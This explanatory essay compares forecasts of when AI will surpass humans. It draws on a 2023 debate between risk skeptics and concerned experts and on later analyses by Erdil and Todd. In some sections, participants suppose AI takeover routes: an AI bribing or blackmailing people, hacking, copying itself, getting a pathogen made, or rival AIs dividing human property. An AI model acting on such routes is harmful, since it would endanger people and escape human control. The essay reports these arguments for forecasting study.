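# When AI might surpass humans in every domain: the arguments of risk skeptics and of the concerned

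## The question and the two groups who disagree about it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level can be narrow, such as winning a mathematics contest, or broad, such as outperforming people at everything they do. Governments, companies and researchers want these forecasts so they know how long they have to prepare, but the forecasts differ widely. In one 2023 study, the typical member of one group expected AI to overtake humanity as the main force in the world around 2045, while the typical member of another group, after debating the first for eight weeks, expected this to happen in 2450.

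Forecasters' timelines differ partly because they have different levels of AI ability in mind. A system that beats people at 19 of every 20 kinds of mental work can already do most mental work, but if the twentieth kind is hard to automate, it may be a long time before AI can do all of it. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of the study's participants, an AI specialist on the skeptical side, gave much the same reason for expecting gradual change, saying that getting most of the way there is much easier than getting all the way.

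Two levels of AI need separate names. *Powerful AI* means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The term comes from the 2023 study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). *All-domain AI* means AI more capable than humans in every relevant domain.

The two thresholds are further apart than they sound. The definition of powerful AI covers only cognitive work, so a system could qualify without being able to carry a tray or rewire a house. People could still be better in almost 5% of domains, however important those domains are. A system could also qualify while the company that built it kept it in the laboratory. The researchers would count powerful AI as achieved once more than 60% of a standing panel of economists in the United States agreed that AI had passed the 95% mark. A breakthrough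 that the economists had not noticed, or did not believe in, would fail that test.

All-domain AI has no test of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues write of AI with abilities far beyond those of humans "in all relevant domains", and elsewhere of superintelligent AI, "suitably defined", but leave the definition to later work. Which domains are relevant depends on what one is worried about. If the worry is that AI will take power in the physical world, running a factory or repairing a power line may matter as much as proving a theorem.

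### Medians and superforecasters

Timelines usually come as medians. A group's median forecast is the middle answer, such as the sixth of eleven people's dates ordered from earliest to latest. A single person's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2450 may therefore still see a real chance of the event this century. Someone who answers "never" may also think the event is possible, because that answer fits anyone who puts the chance of it ever happening below one half.

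A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the study, helped run the tournaments that popularized the term. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions with short deadlines. In one large competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. On some kinds of questions, experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well across many decades.

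Domain expertise does not obviously make forecasts more accurate either, at least over a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Being a superforecaster or a domain expert is therefore not enough to settle whose forecasts about 2100 to believe.

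### How the study worked

That comparison drew on the tournament that led to the 2023 study. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, had 169 people forecast long-term dangers to humanity. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much.

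Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged for long enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show they can state each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

For the skeptic group, the researchers recruited eleven people from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had explained their reasoning well and had worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers looked for eleven people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion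 a year. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. All eleven counted as domain experts, and several also had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

For eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum, wrote out reasons for their forecasts, and had a one-to-one video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. The skeptics had reading to do before they began, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, so a lack of preparation is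 unlikely to explain the skeptics' views.

The forecasts had changed little by the end. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited an outside development, the attention that AI had begun to receive from governments and the public.

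Each group had only eleven people, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that if you pick the most skeptical forecasters and the most worried experts, you will find them still skeptical and still worried afterwards. This is a fair comment on the gap between 0.12% and 20%. It applies less to the answers about timing, since the researchers did not choose anyone for a view on when AI would arrive. But a person who thinks all-domain AI is centuries away has an easy reason to put the risk before 2100 near zero, so choosing people by their views on risk probably also meant choosing them partly by their views on timing. Eleven skeptics also can't represent superforecasters in general. Another commenter on the blog claimed to know at least ten superforecasters who were very concerned about AI.

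The date matters as much as the size, because some participants may well have changed their minds since. They gave their forecasts within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A journal version, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, but it still describes the debate from the spring of 2023.

### What the two groups expected

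These are the medians that bear most on timelines, as Rosenberg and colleagues give them.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100, but without wide deployment | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
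| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups nearly agree about powerful AI. Participants estimated the chance that nobody would develop it by 2100, and the group medians were 10% and 12%, which correspond to 90% and 88% chances that someone would. With so few participants, the two-point difference isn't meaningful. Even the "AI skeptics" thought it very likely that, within the lifetime of children already born, machines would outdo people at nearly all paid mental work.

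But the two groups can agree on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 without agreeing on when it will arrive. A person who expects it in 2035 and a person who expects it in 2085 could both answer 90%. The study does not give a median year for powerful AI, so the groups may still disagree about timing within that 77-year window.

The forecasts for 2030 partly show where the two groups disagree. Skeptics were slightly more confident than the concerned that AI would by then reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines (70% against 65%), and they thought it twice as likely that AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems (20% against 10%). They were far more doubtful that an AI would, unprompted, write and release software better than itself at writing AI software (2% against 10%), or that a robot would assemble an intricate model car from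 written instructions (5% against 20%). Skeptics did not expect more of AI on every intellectual task. Most of them were superforecasters, and they gave a lower probability than the concerned to an AI out-forecasting a team of superforecasters (19% against 33%). Participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions.

The two groups' answers separate completely on questions about AI's effects on the world rather than its capabilities. For the question on growth, participants estimated the probability that inflation-adjusted world output would, in any year up to 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. World output has grown by about 3% in a typical year of recent decades, so such growth would be unprecedented in the modern record. The skeptics' answers ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, and the concerned group's from 15% to 75%. The concerned group's median was 43%, even though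 the question excluded output from AI outside human control, which gave participants who feared an early loss of control a reason to answer low.

The displacement question produced the 405-year gap. Participants gave the year, if any, in which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. One person in each group gave no answer. The skeptics' figure of 2450 rests on only ten answers, three of which were "never", so a couple of different recruits might have moved it by a century or more. It supports an estimate of roughly "centuries from now, if at all".

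The skeptics' date of 2450 is for displacement, not all-domain AI. Displacement requires AI with that ability, but also people to put it to use and power to pass to it. Humans might build AI that is better than them at everything and keep it under control. They might choose not to deploy it widely, an outcome the median skeptic gave about a one in five chance. Some skeptics expected people and machines to merge gradually, which would leave the question without a clear answer. Any of these would put displacement long after all-domain AI, or rule it out. The concerned group's median date of 2045 is more informative about all-domain AI. AI would presumably have to be extremely capable to take over as the main force by then, so 2045 is a rough latest date for something close to all-domain AI. Nobody asked the skeptics directly when all-domain AI would arrive, and Rosenberg and colleagues list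 this as an open question.

### What the skeptics are skeptical about

The skeptics in this study doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. They were not necessarily skeptical about AI progress, and the label describes their view of AI's dangers only loosely. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would drive humanity extinct, halve the population or push human well-being very low. The concerned group's median was 40%. The groups differed mainly on when the harm would come. The concerned put 35% on the period before 2100, 3% on the next century and 1% on the roughly eight centuries after that, while the skeptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. (Medians of separate questions need not add up exactly.) A member of the skeptic group wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly regarded even a risk of 0.1% to 1% as frightening, and AI risk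 as a serious and neglected problem.

The concerned also thought a very good future more likely than the skeptics did. They gave a median of 38% to a 2100 in which people have deployed powerful AI and the typical country rates its life above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. The two groups' answers overlapped a good deal, though. The skeptics gave their highest probability, 25.5%, to a world with powerful AI in wide use and life ratings between 4 and 8. The concerned gave this 10%. The median country's rating was about 5.7 when the participants answered, so people in this future would feel roughly as they do now. Overall, the concerned expected AI to change the world enormously and soon, for good or ill, while the skeptics expected the world to absorb powerful AI and remain recognisable.

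Most of the visible disagreement about timelines is therefore about how long AI will take to advance beyond the bar for powerful AI. Anyone who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 must have a median arrival date before then. The skeptics' median date for displacement is 2450, so their group medians imply a gap of at least 350 years between machines that beat people at nearly all mental work and machines that run the world. The concerned group's median date for displacement is 2045, which leaves hardly any room for such a gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also name the time AI will take to get far beyond humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of the disagreement about risk.

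The skeptics wrote that breakthroughs were still missing, that projects always run late, that robots were clumsy, and that people take years to adopt anything new. The concerned replied that existing methods might be enough, that AI would soon speed up its own development, and that a sufficiently capable system could act through people and computers without needing a body.

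## The case for a long wait

The skeptics gave five main arguments for expecting a long wait before AI could cause extinction. In these arguments, a missing breakthrough delays the capability itself, slow adoption delays its spread, and resistance from other AIs mainly delays the harm. Rosenberg and colleagues took the arguments from forum posts, calls and a final survey, and gave each participant a pseudonym. "AGI" in the quotations means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the range of mental work.

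| Argument | A skeptic's words | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| AI still needs breakthroughs | "new conceptual breakthroughs will be required" (Gus) | The capability |
| Development overruns | "much harder than experts think" (James) | The capability |
| Robotics must advance | "the foibles of machines" (Ash) | The capability, if physical work counts, and the harm |
| People adopt new technology slowly | "generational resistance to change" (Blake) | The spread, and harm that depends on it |
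| Advanced AIs would stop deadly rivals | "Self-preserving AGIs will want to halt development of future deadly AGIs" (Kim) | Mainly the harm |

Some of these arguments bear less on all-domain AI than they seem to, because the skeptics were explaining a forecast about extinction. Gus thought breakthroughs were necessary because an AI would have to become sentient, or at least an independent agent, before it posed an extinction risk. But a system might outperform people at every job without being sentient. Clumsy robots could delay all-domain AI, but not powerful AI, which is purely cognitive.

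Ash pointed out that adoption can cause delay twice, because people must first start using the AI, and then someone must build and distribute whatever it invents, including any weapon.

### Delays that add up and odds that multiply

On a call with Stella, a concerned participant, James said that AGI would take longer than people expect, that a superintelligent AI would then take more time to become misaligned (to pursue goals its makers did not intend), and that killing everyone would take a long time after that. He said his answer would have been substantially different if the question had been about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

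Suppose the capability takes 40 years from 2023, misalignment another 15 and the catastrophe another 30. None of these guesses is extreme, but they add up to 85 years, which puts the catastrophe after 2100. Adding them is only right if each stage can't start until the one before it ends. Robots can improve while software improves, so if one needs 40 years and the other 30, both will be ready in 40 years rather than 70. A very capable AI might also shorten the later stages, for example by designing better robots.

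The skeptics also pointed to conditions that must all hold. Flint wrote that extinction would require a series of outcomes and that a failure at any step would make extinction highly improbable. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned.

Take four steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But if a single cause drives them all, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is 50%. The general rule covers both cases:

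P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor after the first is the chance of a step once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the three later steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all four happen is about 26%.

The concerned had reasons to think that each step makes the others more likely. Pascal expected any AI able to kill most people to be smart enough to develop better technology and wait until it could kill everyone. Kim, a skeptic, thought by contrast that the more powerful an AGI is, the less it needs to get rid of people. If Kim is right, capability and motive will rarely occur together, and the chance in the four-step example could be below 6%. We therefore can't tell whether the skeptics' figures are too low just from knowing that the steps are related.

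Some of the concerned applied the same reasoning to survival. Teshi called the skeptics' version "default-success", because the skeptics started from survival and asked what would have to go wrong. Teshi and many of the concerned used "default-failure", starting from extinction and asking what would have to go right. If survival needs four safeguards and each has a 50% chance of working, the same multiplication gives humanity about a 6% chance of surviving. Someone who wants a smaller number for either outcome can always divide it into more steps, so multiplying can make almost anything look unlikely.

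Readers can easily make the same mistake with detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far exceeding people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to get the most important points right, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would have. Multiplying the probabilities of those details gives the chance of that exact story. The main events are much more likely, because they could also happen in many other ways.

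The skeptics' better defence of their low forecasts is that most of the danger lies after 2100. On a call with Wesley, who was in the concerned group, Blake compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car will crash between two closely spaced mile markers. Blake thought the complexity of the world would slow everything down. Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around one in a thousand, but on another platform had put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4%, though that figure may include other causes. A later deadline can greatly raise the chance that every condition in a chain is met. If each of four independent conditions has a 50% chance of holding by one date and a 90% chance by a later one, the chance of all four rises from 6% to 66%.

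Wesley did not see why complexity should protect people, or why nearly all unforeseen developments should turn out well. Blake conceded that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. The moderator asked whether the low forecast came from doubting that such powerful AI would exist by 2100 or from thinking that people are hard to kill, and Blake did not rule out either. Only doubt that such AI would exist by 2100 would be a reason to expect a long wait for AI that surpasses humans in every domain. Multiplying the steps can't establish how long the wait will be without evidence about how long each step takes.

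### Whether rival AIs would protect people

The argument from rival AIs concerns the time between the first dangerous AI and a catastrophe. Stella gave the fullest version when the final survey asked participants for the skeptics' best points. Stella wrote that most stories in which an AI wipes out humanity assume it is much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, there may instead be many AIs of nearly equal ability. An AI that tried to break into military computers would then face others with good reasons to keep it out. A large community of AIs with different interests and amounts of influence might also prefer to keep the current social and economic system going, which would benefit people.

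Other skeptics expected humans to organise the defence. James imagined AIs that hunt for misaligned AIs, with other AIs checking on the hunters, and compared this to an immune system. Ike thought people under attack would have near-equal AIs of their own to fight back with.

None of this does much to delay all-domain AI, since it assumes that many highly capable AIs already exist. Kim's version could delay it, but only if those AIs stopped people from building stronger ones. The argument also fits badly with the claim that AI needs fundamental breakthroughs. If progress depends on a breakthrough, the company that makes it might have an AI with no near-equals for a while. The two arguments are compatible if breakthroughs spread quickly or each brings only a modest gain, but a skeptic who relies on both has to explain why one of these would be true.

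Elsewhere in the debate, Stella argued that a safe AI reduces the risk only if it can stop an unsafe one, and that an AI made safe by tight limits on what it can do presumably can't. Vincent, another concerned participant, thought attack was easier than defence. In Vincent's view, an AI worse than people in many areas could still wipe out humanity if it was very good at hacking, could copy itself and could get someone to make a pathogen. A defender would have to stop every such attempt, and being slightly smarter than the attacker might not be enough.

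Even AIs that keep each other in check might not protect people. They could find it easier to agree on how to divide what people own than to fight over it. The European powers of the 1880s were rivals, but they still negotiated rules for dividing up Africa. Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover by one AI less likely, but people could still slowly lose control to many AIs that have no particular reason to keep them in charge.

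### Erdil's case for decades

The most detailed later case for a long wait is Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, expects AI to transform the economy eventually. His median estimate was about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work (all jobs that people can do from home), with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. This milestone differs from all-domain AI because it excludes physical work and requires AI to be doing the jobs, not just able to do them.

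Twenty years from 2025 is 2045, the year in which the median concerned participant had expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. The events differ, but Erdil's long wait is far closer to the concerned group's expectations than to the skeptics' 2450. 80,000 Hours (2025), an organisation that gives career advice, described a similar change in the wider debate, from whether AGI was possible this century to whether it is a few years or 30 years away.

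Erdil's first premise is that revenue is the best trend to extrapolate. He estimated that workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely, and took this as the revenue AI would need to reach. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold roughly $100 billion worth of graphics processors (GPUs) in 2024. Growing from there to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years if revenue doubles every year.

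But Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown in a roughly straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would need about 250 years. Erdil thought this much too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation.

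Erdil acknowledged that the 30% is a judgement, but argued that any substantial slowdown would lead to a wait of decades. A bigger problem is that revenue measures the use of AI, not its abilities. If companies are slow to adopt a system that could already do their remote work, or if competition makes it very cheap, revenue will reach $20 trillion long after the capability arrives, or never.

Erdil's second premise is that AI will not greatly speed up its own development through better software alone. Researchers also need real-world data and computing power for experiments, and their work is messier than a coding test. He expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He called these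 arguments "not very strong" and gave such a speed-up about a 50% chance if they failed, which implies he saw about a 20% chance of their failing.

The third premise is that AI workers will at first need as much computing power as the people they replace. Erdil drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but he put their advantage at less than tenfold for longer tasks such as researching a report. He assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to only four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would, after 20 years, buy about ten times the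 combined capacity of all human brains on Earth.

This may be a reasonable guide to when AI could do everyone's remote work, but AI could change the world well before then. Four million tireless researchers would be a very large workforce if a company put them all to work on AI, and it might instead run fewer of them much faster. So the third premise supports a long wait only if the second is also right.

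Erdil expects growth to accelerate sharply once AI has automated work broadly, because the whole economy will then be producing more chips and data. He expects this acceleration to take longer still. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060.

Erdil has since left Epoch AI for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, as Fortune reported. In May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AI already beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks, but that engineers had to keep it on "a very short leash". Mechanize now tells job applicants that humans writing code is "too slow" and that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents. People still direct the work, so this isn't full automation, but AI has taken over much of a job it could only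 assist with in 2025. Erdil's 20-year median also predates a shift among other forecasters. In FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, every forecaster who changed their median between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The evidence on his premises since then is mixed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That is far short of a tenfold speed-up, but Erdil did not expect this acceleration before AI had automated much of the economy. His view that real work is messier than tests has held up better. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and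 Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

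## The case for a short wait

Two of the concerned, Quentin and Zoe, thought the skeptics had a good point about how long it takes to bring AI into the economy. But a company that builds a better AI can use it to build the next one without waiting for customers. If that goes well, AI could surpass people in every domain fairly soon, even if hospitals and law firms adopt it slowly.

Rosenberg and colleagues list five main arguments the concerned group makes about timing: existing methods may be enough, human-level AI would quickly speed up further progress, AI doesn't need robots to affect the physical world, progress is fast and likely to stay fast, and AI development speeds itself up.

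The argument about robots has the least to do with when AI will surpass humans in every domain. Quentin thought an AI could act through computer systems or people it had bribed or blackmailed. Such an AI could cause very large harm even if it couldn't do physical work itself.

### Combining what already exists

Not all of the concerned thought that more computing power would be enough. Ume denied that adding it to the models of 2023 would produce superintelligent AI, or even a system that could improve itself until it became superintelligent. Ume expected superintelligence to come from thinking a little beyond current methods and "cleverly combining the ingredients that we already have", provided that computing power kept growing as it had. Ume would not go into detail on a fairly public forum, so the prediction is hard to assess.

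Zoe thought the mechanism underlying AI models might be similar enough to people's that adding some machinery for long-term planning and more senses would produce something close to a human.

This is closer to the skeptics' position than it appears. Gus thought that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, including a better grasp of causality. If someone finds a way to make AI plan years ahead, Gus could call it a breakthrough and Ume a clever combination. They differ more on how long such discoveries take. Blake, another skeptic, thought people would probably one day build an AI that could invent extinction-level technology, but probably not in the next 77 years.

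The concerned pointed to recent progress. Xander estimated that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years, with another tenfold gain from higher spending. Some skeptics saw this as a strong argument. Asked in the final survey for the concerned group's best arguments, James wrote that AI had recently progressed much faster than expected and that there was reason to expect this to continue.

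Published AI researchers had also been too cautious. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents to a 2022 survey thought AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027, but it could definitely do so by 2024. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do soon. It is weaker evidence about when AI will surpass humans in the last few domains, which may be last because they are unusually hard.

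### Before and after human-level AI

Rosenberg and colleagues list self-acceleration twice because it could happen at two stages. Partial automation can speed up research while AI is still worse than people at much of the work. An AI that writes code lets researchers run more experiments, which help them build an AI that can do more of the work. Xander described this as a feedback loop.

Human-level AI could have a much larger effect. Xander thought it would be far cheaper to run than existing research teams. A company could also run many copies at once, each thinking faster than a person does. Teshi expected this to speed up progress in ways that hiring more people could not.

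Suppose human-level AI is 10 years of work away at today's pace, and all-domain AI is another 10 years beyond that. If AI tools make research 1.5 times as fast until human-level AI arrives, the first stage takes just under seven years. If human-level AI then makes research ten times as fast as today, the second stage takes one year. Evidence that current AI tools help researchers is mostly relevant to the first stage. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reviewed the signs of acceleration in 2026 and found them less decisive than they first look.

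The concerned expected the last step to be short because AI research could easily be one of the domains in which powerful AI beats people. If it is, AIs that are better at research than any human will be working on whatever AI still can't do. The skeptics expected the remaining tasks to be the hardest, which may well be true, but the concerned expected far more research effort to go into them.

Not all of them expected this to happen within days or months. Pascal's main route to an existential catastrophe began with an economy growing by 15% a year. Growth would exceed 100% a year one to ten years later, and AI would be able to cause the catastrophe one to ten years after that, or 2 to 20 years from the start.

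The concerned did not think a sudden jump was likely by 2030 either. The median concerned participant gave a 16.5% chance that the computing power needed to match the best AI on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month by then. Both groups tended to see such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself.

### How 20 years of work could take six

Suppose 20 years of work remain at today's pace, but research speed rises smoothly and doubles every two years. The first two years bring 2.9 years of progress at today's pace, the next two bring 5.8, and the two after that bring 11.5. The total is just over 20, so the work takes about six years.

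For any amount of work W, measured in years at today's pace, the time needed is:

T = 2 × log2(1 + W × ln 2 / 2)

This follows from adding up the speed at each moment, which after t years is 2^(t/2) times today's. The answer changes a lot if the speed stops rising.

| What happens to research speed | Time for 20 years of work | Time for 400 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 6 years | 14 years |
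| Stops at four times today's | 7 years | 102 years |
| Stops at twice today's | 11 years | 201 years |
| Never rises | 20 years | 400 years |

The column for 400 years helps explain the 405-year gap between the two groups' dates for AI displacing humans. Having 20 times as much work left adds only about eight years if research keeps accelerating, but 190 years if research speed levels off at twice today's. How far research can accelerate is therefore the question whose answer would most change a forecast. To finish 400 years of work in 14 years, research would have to end up about 140 times as fast as it is today.

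The example also works only if all the remaining work can go faster. If researchers have to wait for a new chip factory, or for months of data from real robots, writing code more quickly won't help them much. The 20-year figure must also already account for discoveries becoming harder to make. And today's pace depends on companies adding computing power and researchers very quickly. If they can't keep doing that, AI will have to speed up research just to keep progress from slowing.

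### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd made a fuller case for a short wait in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He defines AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. This is close to powerful AI, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 is not a forecast of all-domain AI by then.

Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and agent scaffolding.

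In pretraining, developers give a neural network trillions of pieces of data, mostly text, and have it predict the missing parts. They adjust the network each time to make its predictions more accurate. Todd estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms tripled what developers could do with a given amount of computing power each year. Together, these give twelvefold growth a year in "effective" computing power. Over five years, that is an increase of about 250,000 times, roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. Todd thought developers could make another leap of this size by around 2028. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the cost of training such a model at about $10 billion.

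Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. They set it problems with answers they can check, such as mathematics puzzles, and strengthen the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1, which scored 70% in 2024, about as well as the PhDs. Developers can also train the next model on the correct solutions, so they depend less on finding new text. Todd was optimistic about this method, but AI still mastered a hard mathematics benchmark years before he expected.

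A trained model can think for longer if it is given more computation when it answers. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. By his estimate, a customer who paid 100,000 times more for an answer could get one now that would otherwise require waiting two years for a better model. Developers can also train a new model to give these expensive answers immediately, let the new model think for longer, and repeat the process.

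Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model a memory and tools so it can plan, act, look at the results and try again. Small improvements in reliability make agents much better at long tasks. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. In March 2025, Todd wrote that agents worked "a bit", and he was less sure of this driver than of the others. By early 2026, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

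Ume's 2023 prediction fits this history fairly well. Researchers already knew about large neural networks, reinforcement learning and software tools, and much of the later progress came from combining them. Todd did not assume these four drivers would be enough, though. A new one had appeared every year or two, and he expected at least one more by 2030.

### Why Todd focuses on 2030

Todd does not expect companies to keep increasing computing power and research staff at the current rate much beyond 2030. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so AI can't keep taking a larger share for long. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that chip factories need. Todd thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, the computing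 power for training AI would grow by about 50% a year, down from a recent three- to fivefold increase each year.

Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If growth in the number of researchers slowed sharply too, it might take five to seven. An AI that made research three times as fast would do little more than cancel out this slowdown.

Todd therefore expects AI either to become good enough by around 2030 to keep progress going, or to start improving much more slowly. In March 2025 he thought the two outcomes were about equally likely. In the October 2026 update, he gave roughly a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to those effects arriving more slowly, but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of fairly normal life. He warned that his estimates could easily change by 25 percentage points depending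 on the day.

The fast path depends heavily on AI doing AI research. 80,000 Hours describes how this could fit three to five years of progress into less than one, and perhaps take AI from just short of AGI to far beyond it within months. The effect on the wait for all-domain AI depends on how much work is left. If 20 years of work remained, one such year would still leave 15 to 17, which would go quickly only if the acceleration continued.

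### The weaknesses Todd conceded

Todd thought the best argument against his view was that AI might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones that require a lot of background knowledge. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on such tasks, because nobody can check the answers quickly, and the training data contains few examples of people doing them from start to finish.

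Much professional work is like this. Software engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much work done. AI would then remain a very good tool. Once it had automated all the tasks with checkable answers, revenue would stop growing, free models would catch up with the best paid ones, and companies would have less money for further progress.

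Todd conceded that there could be other obstacles. AI might need years of real-world data to learn some jobs, or a breakthrough that lets it keep learning from a few examples as people do. Thinking alone might not produce much new science if innovation depends on trying things out across the economy, which would require robots. He also cited the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, as a reason to expect unforeseen obstacles. He thought people could eventually overcome most of these problems, but that the problems could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

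His main reply is that AI is also improving at longer and messier tasks. He relies on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In September 2026, the best models could do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If progress continues at the rate since 2024, they will manage month-long tasks in 2028.

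But METR's tasks come from coding, AI research and cybersecurity, where AI is strongest, and a task can be long without being vague. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, which supports Todd's view, but Naam's data on real research is evidence against it.

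## Whether existing methods are enough

In the 2023 debate, Gus expected that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs to surpass humans in every domain, while Ume expected a clever combination of existing methods to be enough. These methods are large neural networks, reinforcement learning, extra computation at answer time and agent scaffolding. If they are enough, the timing depends mostly on how quickly companies can add computing power and fix known weaknesses. If they aren't, it depends on when someone makes the necessary breakthroughs, which is much harder to forecast.

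### How existing methods work

A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, broken into words and pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During pretraining, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of the error is

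error = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If it gave 50%, the error is 0.69. If it gave 1%, the error is 4.6. The software works out how a small change to each weight would have affected the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Over trillions of tokens, the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help to predict text.

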